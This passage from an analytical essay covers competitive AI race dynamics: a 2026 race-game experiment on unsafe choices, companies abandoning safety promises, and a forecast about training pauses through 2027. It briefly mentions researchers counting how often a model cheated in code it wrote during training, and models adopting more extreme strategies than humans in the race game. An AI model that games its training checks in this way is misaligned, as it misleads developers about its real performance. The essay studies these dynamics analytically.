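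In the nearest thing to a controlled test, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played an AI race game in pairs (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*). In each round, a player who chose safe development moved forward one step, while a player who chose unsafe development moved forward one and a half steps and earned more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being the last.

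Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. In an unplanned analysis, however, they found that the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high when the opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also seemed more willing to take risks, though the evidence for this was weaker. The results suggest that a race can make people careless even when they bear the risk themselves.

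But the game leaves out most of the countervailing mechanisms. The players had no customers, employees or regulators, and an unsafe winner harmed nobody else. The game can therefore test whether the incentive exists, but not how strong it is in a real company. Researchers could build more complicated games and have language models play the companies, but models may be poor substitutes for executives. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), models played this same game and adopted more extreme strategies than people did.

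A further problem is that people in the industry know the argument. Theories of gravity don't affect how a leaf falls, but Anthropic's leaders had the race in mind when they dropped their promise to pause. If every company drops its promises because it expects the others to, the forecast of a race to the bottom helps to cause one. The forecast can also help to prevent one, since the same fear led Amodei to propose limits that would bind everyone.

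This knowledge also makes the companies' stated reasons less useful as evidence. A company that wants to abandon an expensive promise can blame its competitors, and one whose new model is late for technical reasons can say it is being careful. Companies also announce their restraint and keep quiet about tests they skipped, so a list of public events probably makes the countervailing mechanisms look stronger than they are. Researchers studying training can at least read the code a model wrote and count how often it cheated.

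### What can still be forecast

The record supports a forecast that AI companies are likely to weaken or drop promises that would make them lose their lead before promises to publish reports or admit evaluators, as long as rivals remain free to go on. Anthropic's policy followed this pattern in February, but one case is a small basis for a rule, and the delay in November is partial evidence against it.

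A more precise forecast combines the incentive with what is known about present conditions. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a company that stopped for half a year would probably lose any lead it had. So, unless a law or binding agreement limits the speed of all the leading American developers, none of them will go six months without training a more capable model before the end of 2027 while a leading American rival continues. A probability of about 85% seems reasonable. Anthropic's delay would have to last more than four times its announced minimum to prove the forecast wrong, but its leaders have already done something they recently suggested was impossible.

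The forecast would fail if, for instance, Anthropic had still not resumed training in May 2027 and OpenAI had continued throughout. That would show that something had outweighed the incentive, not that the incentive was absent. To test for the incentive, researchers could look at how long companies test their models before release. In the public version of the 2013 model, the leader's safety falls as its lead shrinks. If competition works this way, companies should spend less time on testing when a rival has just caught up with them. If testing times stayed the same over several years of close races, the incentive would be weaker than most people in the industry believe. Outsiders can't check this now, but evaluators inside the companies could record when each training run began and how long the tests took.
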